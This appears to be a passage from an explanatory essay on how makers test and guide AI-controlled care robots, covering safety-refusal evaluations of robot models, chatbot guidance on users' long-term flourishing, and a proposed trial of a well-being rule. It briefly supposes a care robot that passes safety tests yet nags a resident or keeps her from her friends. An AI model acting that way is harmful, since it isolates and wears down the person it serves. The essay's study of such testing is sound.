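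The company reports that its newer models do better. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the model outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and resumed work once the area was clear. Parada describes another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which checks whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises tasks it can't do and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

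*Inspect Robots* (2026) tested whether six recent language models controlling robots would refuse four unsafe instructions. Four of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. A care robot needs to pass tests like these, but it could pass them all and still nag the resident every morning or keep her from her friends. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's official summary of the model, prohibits using it for safety-critical work, including in healthcare, which would probably rule out using it in the medication robot.

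### Guidance about long-term well-being

Companies that make chatbots have written more about slow harms. Anthropic's 2026 constitution directs its Claude models to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid encouraging reliance that users would not endorse on reflection. In 2025 OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, with a section on real-world ties. The section discourages conduct that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on the model.

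Such guidance would suit a companion robot better than a rule about safety and well-being in general, because it specifies the harm the makers should look for. But the language model still has to judge what counts as flourishing or unhealthy reliance. An hour's conversation may be what a lonely resident needs on a single evening. The harm appears only over months, and a robot that considers each conversation separately may never notice it. A more specific rule, such as suggesting that she call her sister if they haven't spoken for a week, would be easier to follow and to test.

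Testing whether a model obeys its rules does not test whether people live better when it does. The scores of Sermanet and colleagues measure how often a model agrees with people about which instructions are undesirable. People can misjudge this, just as the healthy volunteers misjudged how miserable life on dialysis would be. Similarly, grading a chatbot's conversations against its guidance can show that the model followed the guidance, but not that the guidance was good for anyone.

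The makers could test whether a rule improves well-being by giving two groups of residents robots that differ only in that rule. One group's robots might suggest calling a friend or relative after a resident has gone a week without contact, while the other group's robots never would. After a year, the makers would compare the groups' life satisfaction and social contact, looking separately at residents who had nobody to call. If the suggestion made those residents feel lonelier, the makers should change the rule, even if the robots had followed it correctly.
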